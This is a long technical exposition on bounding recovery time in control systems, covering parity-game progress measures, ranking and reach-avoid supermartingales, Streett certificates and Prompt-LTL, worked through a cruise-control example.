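The lifting algorithm finds the smallest values that satisfy these conditions. It starts with zero everywhere, then repeatedly picks a state whose value violates its condition and raises that value just enough to satisfy it. The algorithm uses the successor that allows the lowest value if the state belongs to the controller, and the one that forces the highest if it belongs to the disturbance. The order of lifting doesn't affect the result. As *Improved Set-based Symbolic Algorithms for Parity Games* (2017) recounts, the states whose final values are below $\top$ are exactly those from which the controller can win.

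The algorithm also needs a limit beyond which it raises a state to $\top$. For each odd priority $i$, component $i$ never needs to exceed $n_i$, the number of states with priority $i$. Suppose the controller follows a winning strategy that depends only on the current state (one always exists if the controller can win a parity game). In a stretch of the run with no priority below $i$, no state of priority $i$ can appear twice, because the disturbance could then repeat the loop between the two appearances forever and win. Mukund states the underlying fact, that in games where only one player still has choices, a measure exists exactly when the lowest priority on every simple cycle is even.

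The range of possible values, leaving out $\top$, therefore has size

$$\prod_{i \text{ odd}} (n_i + 1).$$

### A bound on each violation

Take priorities 0 for compliant states and 1 for violating ones. The measure is now a single number between 0 and $n_1$, or $\top$. At a violating state it must fall. At a compliant state it may rise to any value below $\top$. If a run passes through violating states $v_1, \dots, v_k$ and then reaches a compliant state $w$,

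$$\rho(v_1) > \rho(v_2) > \dots > \rho(v_k) > \rho(w) \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k \le \rho(v_1) \le n_1.$$

Every unbroken stretch of violation lasts at most $n_1$ steps, and the value at the first violating state gives a bound that is often tighter.

For a small game, suppose the vehicle has a cruise control with an intermittent fault.

| State | Condition | Who moves | Possible next states |
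|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | compliant | disturbance | faulty, speeding |
| Speeding | violating | controller | faulty (by braking), resetting |
| Resetting | violating | no choice | repaired |
| Repaired | compliant | no choice | repaired |

Braking brings the vehicle under the limit at once but leaves the fault in place. Resetting the cruise control removes the fault, but the vehicle stays over the limit for one more step.

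All four states start at 0. In the first round of lifting, the speeding and resetting states both rise to 1, since each must exceed a successor at 0. The faulty state has priority 0, so it stays at 0 even though the disturbance can move from it to a state with value 1. Nothing changes in the second round, because the speeding state needs to exceed only the better of its two successors, the faulty state at 0.

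So the least measure gives the speeding state a value of 1, and the controller achieves it by braking. There are two violating states, so $n_1 = 2$, but the controller can guarantee that each violation lasts only one step. The fault may cause another violation straight away. Each time it does, the measure rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

In this two-priority case, the least measure of a violating state is its attractor rank with respect to the compliant states from which the controller can keep winning. The restriction to winning states matters in the earlier example of the burnt-out brakes. The state in which the vehicle is under the limit without working brakes is compliant, but the disturbance can move from it to permanent speeding, so lifting raises its measure to $\top$. The speeding state must then get its measure from gentle braking, which gives 2.

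If the controller and the disturbance take turns within each control step, the states between their moves can have priority 2. This leaves the winner unchanged because priorities 0 and 1 still decide it. During a violation, the measure cannot rise at these intermediate states but doesn't have to fall there, so its value counts control steps instead of individual moves and doesn't need to be halved.

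### A bound on all violations together

If the compliant states in the same graph have priority 2 instead, the comparison at a compliant state includes the component for priority 1, so the measure can no longer rise there. It falls at every violating state. An infinite run that starts at $v$ therefore contains at most $\rho(v)$ violating steps in total, and $\rho(v) \le n_1$.

Lifting takes longer this time. Each row of the table uses the values in the row above.

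| Round | Faulty | Speeding | Resetting | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In round 2, the faulty state's value rises to 1 because the disturbance can move from it to the speeding state. In round 3, both successors of the speeding state have value 1, so its value rises to 2. By round 5, braking leads to a state with value 2 and resetting leads to one with value 1, so the controller has to reset. The best strategy has changed from braking every time to accepting one longer violation that removes the cause.

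In this game, the value after round $k$ is the largest number of violating states that the disturbance can force among the first $k$ states of the play. If the vehicle had no reset, the only violating state would be the speeding one, and $n_1$ would be 1. Lifting would raise the speeding state and then the faulty state to 1. The speeding state would then need a value of 2, which is over the cap, so it would rise to $\top$, and the faulty state would then rise to $\top$ too. The controller can't stop the violations in that version, although it can end each one in a single step.

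The final value of 2 for the faulty state means that a vehicle starting there will spend at most two steps in total over the limit, but it doesn't bound when those steps occur. The disturbance can leave the vehicle in the faulty state for any number of steps before the fault takes effect, and the measure stays at 2 throughout. No certificate could bound the time, because for any proposed deadline, some run has its first violation later. An engineer could use the number to plan for the total wear or damage from violations, but not to determine when the vehicle will be safe from then on.

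The count becomes a deadline if the target set is closed, because all violating steps then come at the start of the run and the last one occurs within the first $\rho(v)$ steps. If faults have priority 0, the measure can rise only when a fault occurs, so at most $n_1$ violating steps follow the last fault. If the compliant states are also closed in the absence of faults, the system recovers within $n_1$ steps of the first state after the last fault.

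### Several odd priorities

A requirement may need more priorities if it combines assumptions about the surroundings with several conditions to restore. Suppose there are three odd priorities, 1, 3 and 5, with 10 states each. A value is then a triple such as $(4, 0, 10)$, with each component between 0 and 10, so there are $11^3 = 1{,}331$ values, plus $\top$.

The figure 1,331 is a limit on how often the algorithm can raise a single state's tuple, and so on how long the computation can take. It is not a recovery time. The loop has only 30 states with odd priorities. In an unbroken stretch of these states, the whole tuple decreases at every step, so no state can occur twice and the stretch lasts at most 30 steps.

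The reasoning from the two small games also applies when states with even priorities come in between. Between one visit to a priority below $i$ and the next, the run visits priority $i$ at most $n_i$ times. The time this takes depends on the even priorities above $i$, because the disturbance can keep the run at those indefinitely. A measure with several components therefore bounds the number of bad events, but it bounds the time only for stretches without such waiting.

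### From a written rule to a game

An engineer has to turn a rule, such as "every violation is followed by recovery", into priorities. If recovery means only that the violation has ended, the states themselves contain enough information to do this. But recovery often requires more. For example, the designers might require a vehicle that has exceeded the speed limit to slow to 3 units below it before resuming normal driving. A vehicle at 1 unit below the limit may or may not still need to recover, depending on what happened before.

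We can track this with an automaton, a small machine that reads the run one state at a time and updates a finite memory. Here the memory has two settings, "clear" and "pending". A violation sets it to pending, and slowing to 3 units below the limit sets it back to clear. Clear has priority 0 and pending has priority 1. If the memory is clear infinitely often, no violation stays pending forever. The run therefore obeys the rule exactly when the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

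The game runs on pairs, each made of a state of the loop and a setting of the memory. Suppose the excess speed $x$ takes whole values from $-3$ to 3. The pairs are:

- clear, with $x$ from $-3$ to 0, which makes four pairs of priority 0;
- pending, with $x$ from $-2$ to 3, which makes six pairs of priority 1.

Three speeds are above the limit, but $n_1$ is now 6. If the controller can win, it can complete every recovery within six steps of the violation that started it. A second violation while the first is pending doesn't restart the count, since both clear at the same moment.

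The automaton has to be deterministic so that the run so far determines the memory. Otherwise, the controller might have to choose between memory settings based on what the disturbance will do later.

Memory grows quickly with the number of rules. Ten rules of this kind need ten pending flags, which have 1,024 combinations. The recoveries also need not all be complete at the same moment, so the automaton has to check the rules in rotation and show priority 0 once per round. The measure then bounds the length of a round. A violation that begins just after its rule is checked may have to wait for the next round, which roughly doubles the deadline for any single rule.

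The rule needs no deadline because the game is finite. In prompt temporal logic, by contrast, the rule explicitly requires a uniform bound. Shields for learned policies can use winning strategies from such games to decide which actions to block.

### Faster algorithms for many priorities

For a game with $n$ states, $m$ edges and $c$ priorities, *Improved Set-based Symbolic Algorithms for Parity Games* gives the running time of Jurdziński's algorithm as

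$$O\!\left(m \cdot \left(\frac{n}{\lfloor c/2 \rfloor}\right)^{\lfloor c/2 \rfloor}\right).$$

The cruise-control game has two priorities, so this is proportional to $m \cdot n$, which is manageable for large models. It becomes harder to manage as $c$ grows, because $c$ is in the exponent.

Emerson and Jutla asked in 1991 whether an algorithm could find the winner of a parity game in polynomial time. According to *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, earlier results suggested that the problem was unlikely to be among the hardest in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. The best general algorithms still took about $n^{O(\sqrt{n})}$ steps. In 2017, Calude and colleagues found the algorithm presented in that paper, the first to run in quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent grows only logarithmically. *An Ordered Approach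 to Solving Parity Games in Quasi Polynomial Time* (2017) quotes their bound as $O(n^{\lceil \log c + 6 \rceil})$ and reduces memory use to nearly linear.

Jurdziński and Lazić (2017), in *Succinct progress measures for solving parity games*, solved parity games in quasi-polynomial time by keeping the lifting procedure and encoding the measure more compactly. Fijalkow (2018), in *An Optimal Value Iteration Algorithm for Parity Games*, explained the gain by treating the possible values as leaves of a tree that must be large enough to hold any measure the game could require. Jurdziński's original tuples correspond to a tree of exponential size, and the succinct ones to a tree of quasi-polynomial size. Fijalkow concluded that the succinct algorithm is optimal within this framework, so a polynomial algorithm would have to work differently. Dell'Erba and Schewe (2022), in *Smaller Progress Measures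 and Separating Automata for Parity Games*, reduced the number of values further, though it still grows quasi-polynomially.

These improvements matter less for models of moderate size than the change in growth rate suggests. With 20 priorities and 10 states for each, the original range has $11^{10}$ values, about 26 billion, while the bound quoted for Calude and colleagues is $200^{11}$, or about $2 \times 10^{25}$. Both bounds omit constant factors, so the comparison is rough, but the older method's bound is still smaller even when its range is multiplied by the number of edges.

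Worst-case bounds are also a poor guide to actual speed. *From Quasi-Dominions to Progress Measures* (2020) reports that progress-measure solvers "typically perform very poorly in practice". One reason is that the measures of states the controller cannot win may climb through a very long range of values before they reach $\top$. The paper adds information to the measure so the solver can skip many of these values, and reports that the resulting solver is orders of magnitude faster than both the classic and the quasi-polynomial versions of small progress measures.

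*Oink* (2018), a collection of parity-game solvers, uses simpler remedies. It lowers the cap on a component when states of the corresponding priority reach the top value, and it runs measures for both players side by side. It also occasionally stops lifting and computes an attractor to the states that can still rise. One player wins every state outside that attractor, so the solver can settle those states immediately.

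The 1991 question may have an answer. *Attractors Is All You Need* (2025), a preprint, claims an algorithm that runs in $O(n^2 (n+m))$ time by removing regions whose winner is certain. Fijalkow's result doesn't rule this out, because the algorithm doesn't lift a measure, but the claim needs independent checking before anyone builds on it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model that claim quasi-polynomial algorithms for parity games and the related mean-payoff and stochastic games. These manuscripts are at different stages of verification. Calude and colleagues had already reached quasi-polynomial time for parity games.

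A faster solver may also not provide the recovery time. The components of the original tuples are counts, so a single component could be read above as a number of steps. A succinct measure replaces these counts with ordered labels, and a solver based on removing regions may return only the winner and a strategy. With priorities 0 and 1, the recovery time is easy to recompute by restricting the game to the states from which the controller can win, then calculating attractor ranks to the compliant states among them. This gives the shortest worst-case recovery time that still allows every later violation to end.

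## Ranking supermartingales and random disturbances

The speeding vehicle's recovery time has no upper bound if a slope can add 3 units of speed at any step. It may still recover quickly on average if such steep stretches are only occasional.

Suppose the slope adds 1 unit with probability 0.7 and 3 units with probability 0.3, independently at each step, while the controller still removes 2. The excess speed falls by 1 with probability 0.7 and rises by 1 with probability 0.3, so on average it falls by 0.4 per step. A ranking supermartingale turns this kind of average decrease into a bound on the recovery time.

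### The definition

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above its current value. An example is the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan (2013), in *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales*, used supermartingales to prove that programs with random choices stop with probability 1. According to *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017), the key property of their definition is that the average decrease must be at least some constant $\varepsilon > 0$ wherever the program has not stopped.

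Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, carried the idea over to controllers. In their model, the next state is $f(x, \pi(x), \omega)$, where $\pi$ is the controller and $\omega$ is a disturbance drawn afresh from a fixed probability distribution at each step. A ranking supermartingale for a target set is a continuous function $V$ that is nonnegative everywhere and satisfies

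$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(f(x, \pi(x), \omega))\big] \le V(x) - \varepsilon$$

at every state $x$ outside the target set. This is Floyd's ranking condition with an average in place of a certain decrease, so $V$ may rise on any single step.

For the vehicle, $V(x) = \max(x, 0)$ works with $\varepsilon = 0.4$. From $x = 1$, for example, the next value is 0 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.6.

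The requirement that $V$ be nonnegative matters more here than for ordinary ranking functions, which can safely go negative inside the target set. Takisaka, Qing and Zhang (2026), in *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification*, show why with a known counterexample in which $V$ stays at 0 while a loop runs. The loop exits with probability 1/4 in its first round, 1/8 in its second, and half the previous probability in each later round. On exit, $V$ drops to $-4$, $-8$, $-16$ and so on. The average decrease is therefore exactly 1 in every round, but it comes entirely from drops that become larger and less likely. The exit probabilities add up to only 1/2, so the loop runs forever at least half the time.

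If $V$ never goes below $-m$, adding $m$ to $V$ makes it nonnegative. Lechner and colleagues do this with the neural networks they train as certificates. The shift doesn't affect the proof that recovery is certain, but it adds $m/\varepsilon$ to the bound on the expected recovery time.

### Three bounds on the recovery time

Let $T$ be the recovery time from a starting state $x_0$. Lechner and colleagues derive three bounds on $T$ from a ranking supermartingale $V$. The third also requires that $V$ change by at most $c$ in one step.

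$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le \frac{V(x_0)}{\varepsilon}$$

$$\mathbb{P}[T \ge t] \le \frac{V(x_0)}{\varepsilon t}$$

$$\mathbb{P}[T \ge t] \le \exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon V(x_0)}{(c+\varepsilon)^2}\right) \exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2 t}{2(c+\varepsilon)^2}\right)$$

To prove the bound on the expected time, stop the run when it reaches the target set. At each step, the expected value of $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ times the probability that the run has not yet recovered. After $k$ steps, therefore,

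$$0 \le \mathbb{E}[V(x_k)] \le V(x_0) - \varepsilon \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \mathbb{P}[T > j].$$

The sum is at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$ for every $k$, and it approaches the expected recovery time as $k$ grows. The expected recovery time is therefore at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$. Since this bound is finite, the run recovers with probability 1.

From $x = 10$, the vehicle's expected recovery time is at most $10/0.4 = 25$ steps. The bound is exact here because $V$ decreases by 0.4 on average at every speed above the limit, and the vehicle always re-enters the target set at $x = 0$, where $V$ is 0. In general, the expected recovery time may be well below the bound.

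If the expected recovery time is finite from every state, it is itself an exact certificate, much as the attractor rank is the best worst-case ranking. It falls by 1 on average at each step, and for the vehicle it is $2.5x$. *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016) reports that, similarly, Lyapunov ranking functions, which are the same kind of certificate, can prove every case of termination in finite time for programs with countably many states whose only choices are random.

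The second bound follows from Markov's inequality, which holds for any nonnegative random quantity. If the average recovery time is 25 steps, the probability that recovery takes 200 steps or more is at most 25/200 = 0.125.

The exponential bound uses Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a supermartingale can climb if each of its steps is small. The proof applies it to $V(x_k) + \varepsilon k$, stopped when the run recovers. This quantity is a supermartingale because $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ on average while the other term rises by exactly $\varepsilon$. If the vehicle is still speeding when step 200 begins, the quantity has gone from 10 to at least 80, a climb of 70. Each of its steps is at most $c + \varepsilon = 1.4$. Azuma's inequality gives

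$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{70^2}{2 \cdot 200 \cdot 1.4^2}\right) \approx 0.0019.$$

The formula in the theorem drops a small term to make the dependence on $t$ clearer, and gives 0.0022.

The true probability is available for this simple vehicle. From $x = 10$, recovery at step $n$ (an even number, at least 10) has probability

$$\frac{10}{n}\binom{n}{(n-10)/2}\, 0.7^{(n+10)/2}\, 0.3^{(n-10)/2}.$$

Adding these up gives the last column of the table.

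| $t$ | Markov bound | Exponential bound | Exact $\mathbb{P}[T \ge t]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.0003 |
| 200 | 0.125 | 0.0022 | 0.000000024 |

At 200 steps, the exponential bound is about 90,000 times too large and the Markov bound about 5 million times. The exponential bound is useless for short deadlines, since it is at least 1 until $t = 2V(x_0)/\varepsilon$, which is twice the bound on the expected time.

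If a designer wants the chance of a late recovery to be at most 1%, the Markov bound requires a deadline of 2,500 steps and the exponential bound requires 163. The deadline actually needed is 65 steps. The exponential bound is therefore cautious but usable, while the Markov bound would probably lead the designer to reject a good controller.

A small error in the assumed probabilities can change these figures a lot. If the chance of a steep stretch is 0.4 instead of 0.3, the average decrease is 0.2 and the expected recovery time doubles to 50 steps. At 0.5, recovery is still certain but the expected time is infinite, and above 0.5 the vehicle may never recover. If steep stretches come in long runs, as they do in hills, the certificate doesn't apply unless the state also records what kind of road the vehicle is on.

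### An error in the exponential bound as published

In the third bound above, $c$ limits the change in $V$, but in the theorem of Lechner and colleagues it limits the distance between consecutive states. They then assert in their proof that $V$ also changes by at most $c$. This doesn't follow, and Azuma's inequality needs the limit on $V$.

The difference matters even for the vehicle. The function $10\max(x, 0)$ is also a ranking supermartingale, with $\varepsilon = 4$, and it gives the same expected time of $100/4 = 25$ steps. The state still moves by 1 unit per step. With $c = 1$, the published formula bounds the chance of taking 200 steps or more by $e^{16-64}$, or about $10^{-21}$. The true probability is about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, so the bound is false. (The theorem assumes a bounded state space, but capping the excess at 300 would satisfy that without changing anything in the first 200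 steps.)

If $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, one step changes $V$ by at most $L$ times the distance the state moves. Replacing $c$ with this product corrects the formula. For $10\max(x, 0)$, $L$ is 10 and the corrected formula gives 0.0022 again. Lechner and colleagues already compute such an $L$ when they check a certificate, so the correction needs no extra work. Their version is correct as printed if $L$ is at most 1, and the error does not affect the other two bounds.

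### Why stochastic Lyapunov functions give no time bound

Control theorists already had a certificate for random systems, the stochastic Lyapunov function. Lechner and colleagues define it as a function that is positive outside the target set, zero inside it, and strictly lower on average after each step from outside. A ranking supermartingale doesn't have to be zero in the target set, which makes it easier to represent as a neural network, but it must fall by at least a fixed amount on average at each step from outside.

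The fixed amount gives the time bound. For the controller that halves the excess speed at each step, $\max(x, 0)$ is a valid stochastic Lyapunov function, even though the controller never brings the vehicle under the limit.

A stochastic Lyapunov function does give a time bound if its rate of decrease is known, as in the deterministic case. Suppose that each step from outside the target set multiplies the expected value of $V$ by at most $\lambda < 1$, and that $V$ is at least $b > 0$ everywhere outside. Then Markov's inequality gives

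$$\mathbb{P}[T > t] \le \frac{\lambda^t V(x_0)}{b}.$$

One certificate for the vehicle with random slopes is $V(x) = 1.53^x$ above the limit and 0 elsewhere. From any excess $x$, the expected next value is at most $(0.7/1.53 + 0.3 \cdot 1.53)\,V(x)$, so $\lambda$ is about 0.917. The chance of taking 200 steps or more is therefore at most 1.3 in a million, which is over a thousand times smaller than the exponential bound from $\max(x, 0)$ for the same vehicle. A loose bound can thus result from the choice of certificate rather than from the controller.

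### Recovery without entering a forbidden region

A vehicle that gets back under the limit only after reaching a speed at which its tyres lose their grip has not recovered in any useful sense. Suppose the forbidden region is $x \ge 20$. A reach-avoid supermartingale handles this with two levels, $\alpha < \beta$:

- $V$ is nonnegative everywhere, at most $\alpha$ at the starting states, and at least $\beta$ throughout the forbidden region.
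- At every state outside the target set where $V$ is below $\beta$, one step lowers $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$ on average.

The probability that $V$ reaches $\beta$ before the loop enters the target set is at most $\alpha/\beta$, because otherwise its expected value would exceed $\alpha$. So the loop recovers without entering the forbidden region with probability at least $1 - \alpha/\beta$.

With $V(x) = \max(x, 0)$ and a start at $x = 10$, the levels are 10 and 20, which guarantees success only half the time. The function $2^x$ does much better. Its expected next value is $0.7 \cdot 2^{x-1} + 0.3 \cdot 2^{x+1} = 0.95 \cdot 2^x$, so it falls by 5% on average, or at least 0.1 at every speed above the limit. The chance of reaching $x = 20$ first is at most $2^{10}/2^{20}$, about 1 in 1,000. (The exact figure is about 1 in 4,800.)

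This certificate guarantees a probability, not a recovery time. The argument for ranking supermartingales still bounds the expected time until the run recovers or $V$ reaches $\beta$, but runs that enter the forbidden region may never recover. The bound is also poor here, at $1{,}024/0.1 = 10{,}240$ steps, because a function steep enough to give a good probability starts at a very high value.

An engineer can get both numbers by using two certificates. The function $2^x$ gives a bound of 0.001 on the chance that the vehicle enters the forbidden region before it recovers, and $\max(x, 0)$ gives a bound of 0.0022 on the chance that it has done neither before step 200. These bounds add up to 0.0032, so the vehicle recovers in fewer than 200 steps, without reaching $x = 20$, with probability above 0.996.

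### Continuous time

Real vehicles move continuously, and modelling their motion in steps can change the calculated recovery time. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) compare two systems with random noise. In the first, the state loses half its value at each step, so its average falls from 4 to 1 in two steps. In the second, the state decays continuously at a rate of half its current value per unit of time. The same fall then takes about 2.8 units, because the decay slows as the state shrinks.

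Their certificate replaces the average change over one step with the expected rate of change of $V$ at each moment. This rate has one term for the steady motion and another for the noise. The noise term depends on how sharply $V$ curves. A certificate for the noiseless system leaves this term out, so it may be wrong once there is noise.

Neustroev and colleagues also cover what happens after recovery, using four levels, $\alpha_S < \beta_S < \alpha_{RA} < \beta_{RA}$. The upper pair works like $\alpha$ and $\beta$ above, so the system reaches the target set without entering the forbidden region with probability at least $1 - \alpha_{RA}/\beta_{RA}$. The lower pair lies inside the target set. Once $V$ has fallen to $\alpha_S$, the chance that it ever rises back to $\beta_S$ is at most $\alpha_S/\beta_S$, so the system stays in the target set with probability at least $1 - \alpha_S/\beta_S$.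 For example, levels of 0.02, 0.4, 1 and 20 would make both probabilities at least 95%.

Their theorem bounds these two probabilities but guarantees only that the time involved is finite. The required rate of decrease may shrink over time, provided the total possible decrease is infinite. If the rate is at least a constant $\zeta$, the argument for discrete steps carries over, and $V(x_0)/\zeta$ bounds the expected time until the system reaches the target set or $V$ climbs to $\beta_{RA}$. An engineer who wants a time bound from this method should therefore require a constant minimum rate.

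### Repeated recovery

The 25-step figure covers only the first recovery. Lechner and colleagues assume that the system never leaves the target set after entering it, so recovering once is enough. The vehicle on random slopes breaks this assumption, because a steep stretch at $x = 0$ takes it to $x = 1$ even if the controller is braking.

For requirements on endless runs, researchers use Streett supermartingales, which do for random systems roughly what progress measures do for games. They are named after Streett conditions, which express such requirements as pairs of sets of states $(A, B)$. A run satisfies a pair if it visits $A$ only finitely often or visits $B$ infinitely often. If $A$ contains the violating states and $B$ the compliant ones, the pair requires every violation to end. If $B$ is empty, the pair requires violations to eventually stop for good. Combinations of pairs can express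 every omega-regular property, including all parity conditions and most of the temporal requirements that engineers write.

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, state the conditions for one pair. Within a set of states that the system never leaves, a nonnegative function $W$ must

- fall by at least $\varepsilon$ on average at states in $A$ but not in $B$;
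- not rise on average at states in neither set.

At states in $B$, $W$ may rise to any value, just as a progress measure may rise at a compliant state. The system then satisfies the pair with probability 1.

That guarantee gives no time bound, but its conditions sometimes imply one. Between consecutive visits to $B$, the expected number of visits to $A$ is at most $W/\varepsilon$, where $W$ is evaluated at the first state outside $B$. When every state is either violating or compliant, this bounds the expected length of each violation. Suppose the vehicle's controller also brakes at the limit and just below it, so that a new violation can begin only at $x = 1$. With $W(x) = \max(x, 0)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, each new violation lasts 2.5 steps on average. If some states belong to neither $A$ nor $B$, the run may spend a long time in them while $W$ stays constant, so bounding the visits to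 $A$ does not bound the recovery time.

Abate and colleagues obtain $W$ from reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by rewarding it. They give a reward of 1 in $B$ and in states from which the run will never visit $A$ or $B$ again, and they discount later rewards by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. Subtracting the expected total discounted reward from its maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$, gives a valid $W$ if certain conditions hold. One is that the expected time to reach a rewarded state is at most some fixed number $H$ from every state in $A$ but not in $B$.

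So this method needs a bound on the recovery time before it starts, and the resulting certificate implies only a much weaker one. The certificate guarantees a decrease of $\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\gamma^{H-1}$, which is about 0.008 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 25$. Since $W$ can be as high as 10, the bound $W/\varepsilon$ can be up to about 1,250 steps. Abate and colleagues tested their certificates on a small grid world with random moves and checked the probabilities independently with the model checker PRISM.

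Other work makes Streett supermartingales easier to find by relaxing the condition that they be nonnegative. Takisaka and colleagues prove that polynomial certificates remain sound under this relaxation if the random quantities are bounded, an assumption that excludes loops like the counterexample above. On 170 synthetic programs, the relaxed certificates raised the share of successful proofs by 20.0 to 23.5 percentage points. These certificates prove satisfaction with probability 1 but don't give a time bound, since the argument for $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$ requires $V$ to be nonnegative.

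### The 2026 completeness result

A failed search for a certificate may mean that the controller is bad, or that a good controller has no certificate of the required kind. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), in *Complete $\omega$-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, rule out the second possibility for systems with countably many states. They prove that if such a system satisfies an omega-regular property with probability 1, a certificate of their kind exists. If it satisfies the property with a lower probability $p$, certificates exist that prove any lower bound below $p$.

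For each pair $(A, B)$, their method looks for an absorbing region $J$, a set of states outside $A$ from which the chance of ever returning to $A$ is below some fixed number less than 1. It also requires a proof that, from every state in a set $I$, the run will reach $B$, reach $J$ or leave $I$ with probability 1. A run that stays in $I$ and visits $A$ infinitely often but $B$ only finitely often must therefore visit $J$ infinitely often. On each visit to $J$, the chance of never returning to $A$ is at least some fixed positive number, so such runs have probability 0. The probability that the system satisfies the property is therefore at least the probability that it stays in $I$ forever.

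Suppose a vehicle keeps braking even when it is below the speed limit, the model has no lowest speed, and violations must eventually stop for good. Let $J$ be the set of compliant states and $I$ the set of all states. The vehicle always gets back under the limit, and from $x = 0$ the chance that it ever exceeds the limit again is $0.3/0.7$, or about 43%, so violations eventually stop with probability 1.

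Abate and Ichtchenko's certificates bound only a probability. To prove that the run reaches $B$ or $J$, the certificates replace the fixed average decrease with weaker conditions. One version requires that $W$ never rise on average and that it have some chance of falling by some amount at each step. Both the chance and the amount may shrink as $W$ grows. The method can therefore cover systems that recover with probability 1 but have an infinite expected recovery time, which earlier real-valued certificates for these properties could not. A valid certificate of this kind therefore cannot by itself imply that the expected recovery time is finite.

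The result applies to a fixed controller with purely random disturbances. Abate and Ichtchenko leave open whether it extends to systems that also involve choices, such as those of an opponent, and how to find the certificates automatically.

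## When a recovery proof gives a usable number

The certificates described so far range from attractor ranks, which give the exact worst-case recovery time, to supermartingales, which may not even bound the average recovery time. For an engineer who needs a system to recover by a deadline, proofs of recovery fall into four classes.

| What the proof establishes | Example | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
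| Recovery is certain, but no bound exists | A fault sets a counter to any whole number and the controller counts down to zero | None |
| A bound exists, but the proof doesn't compute it | Dijkstra's 1974 argument for his ring of machines | None yet |
| The proof gives a bound that is much too large | $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k$ from 100 down to 1, with $V = x$ | 1,000 steps |
| The proof gives a bound that is exact or nearly so | The same system, with $V = \ln x$ | 44 steps |

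### Certain recovery without a bound

In the countdown example, the controller subtracts 1 at each step, so every run recovers. But no deadline $T$ works for every run, because the fault might have written $T+1$ into the counter. One of the polynomial games described earlier had no bound for the same reason.

*Ackermannian and Primitive-Recursive Bounds with Dickson's Lemma* (Figueira, Figueira and colleagues, 2010) traces this kind of failure to an "uncontrolled" jump from one state to an arbitrarily large next one. If a known function limits how large the state can be at each step, there is again a longest possible run. For example, a 16-bit counter can't hold more than 65,535, so at 1,000 steps per second the countdown takes at most 66 seconds. With a 64-bit counter, the same argument gives a bound of more than 500 million years.

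Chance can also remove the bound on the average recovery time. Suppose the slope adds 1 or 3 units of speed with equal probability while the controller removes 2. The excess speed then goes up or down by 1 with equal probability, which makes it a fair random walk. Let $q$ be the probability that a vehicle 1 unit over the limit ever gets back to the limit. Half the time it does so at once. Otherwise it is 2 units over and has to come down by one unit twice, which has probability $q^2$. So

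$$q = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 q^2,$$

and the only solution is $q = 1$. The vehicle recovers with probability 1.

Let $m$ be the expected number of steps from the same starting point. The same reasoning gives $m = 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2m = 1 + m$, which no finite number satisfies, so the expected recovery time is infinite. Half of the runs recover in one step, but about 8% take 100 steps or more, and about 0.8% take 10,000 or more. An engineer could still promise a 99% probability of recovery within about 6,400 steps.

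In a finite model with fixed probabilities, if recovery is certain, its expected time is finite. Suppose the vehicle can't go more than $N$ units over the limit, and a steep stretch at that maximum leaves its speed unchanged. The expected recovery time from 1 unit over is then $2N$ steps, which is 40 for $N = 20$ and 600 for $N = 300$. The controller is the same in both cases, so an engineer who picked $N$ only to keep the model finite should not trust the result.

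### What finite models guarantee

As the attractor construction showed, the number of states in a finite model bounds its recovery time. Dijkstra's proof that the ring recovers therefore implies a bound. A ring of ten machines, each with ten possible values, has $10^{10}$ states, so it recovers in fewer than 10 billion moves. This bound is correct but far too large to help anyone running the network.

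This bound applies to reaching the target set once, but not to the requirement that violations eventually stop for good. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi's *From Liveness to Promptness* shows this with a three-state system. The system starts in a compliant state, where it can stay for any length of time. It may then pass through a violating state, after which it is compliant forever. As with the cruise control's intermittent fault, the violation can always come later, so no deadline holds for all runs.

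Requirements like this are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose "eventually" operator has no deadline. Kupferman and colleagues add a second operator, "prompt-eventually", and call the result Prompt-LTL. A system satisfies a Prompt-LTL formula if a single number $k$ works as the deadline for every prompt-eventually in the formula, on every run. The user doesn't have to supply $k$. The three-state system satisfies "eventually always compliant" but not the prompt version.

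A prompt requirement can be checked without knowing $k$ by colouring the steps of each run in alternating blocks of green and red. Each prompt event must happen within the current block, within the next one, or at the step just after that. If no block is longer than $k$ steps, no wait is longer than $2k$. The algorithm for designing a controller lets the controller choose when to change colour and requires only that the colours keep alternating forever, so it doesn't search for $k$.

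A bound follows because the controller is finite. Suppose it has $n$ states and some block lasts more than $n+1$ steps. Then the controller must have repeated a state within the block, so the surroundings could make it repeat that loop forever without a colour change, which would violate the requirement. Therefore every block has at most $n+1$ steps, and every wait is at most $2n+2$ steps.

Checking a system against a Prompt-LTL formula is in the same complexity class as checking it against an ordinary LTL formula, and designing a controller is also in the same class for both logics. The deadline can still be very long. Kupferman and colleagues describe formulas of length proportional to $n$ that make the system count through every value of an $n$-bit counter, so the shortest valid deadline grows exponentially with $n$. With 30 bits, it is about a billion steps.

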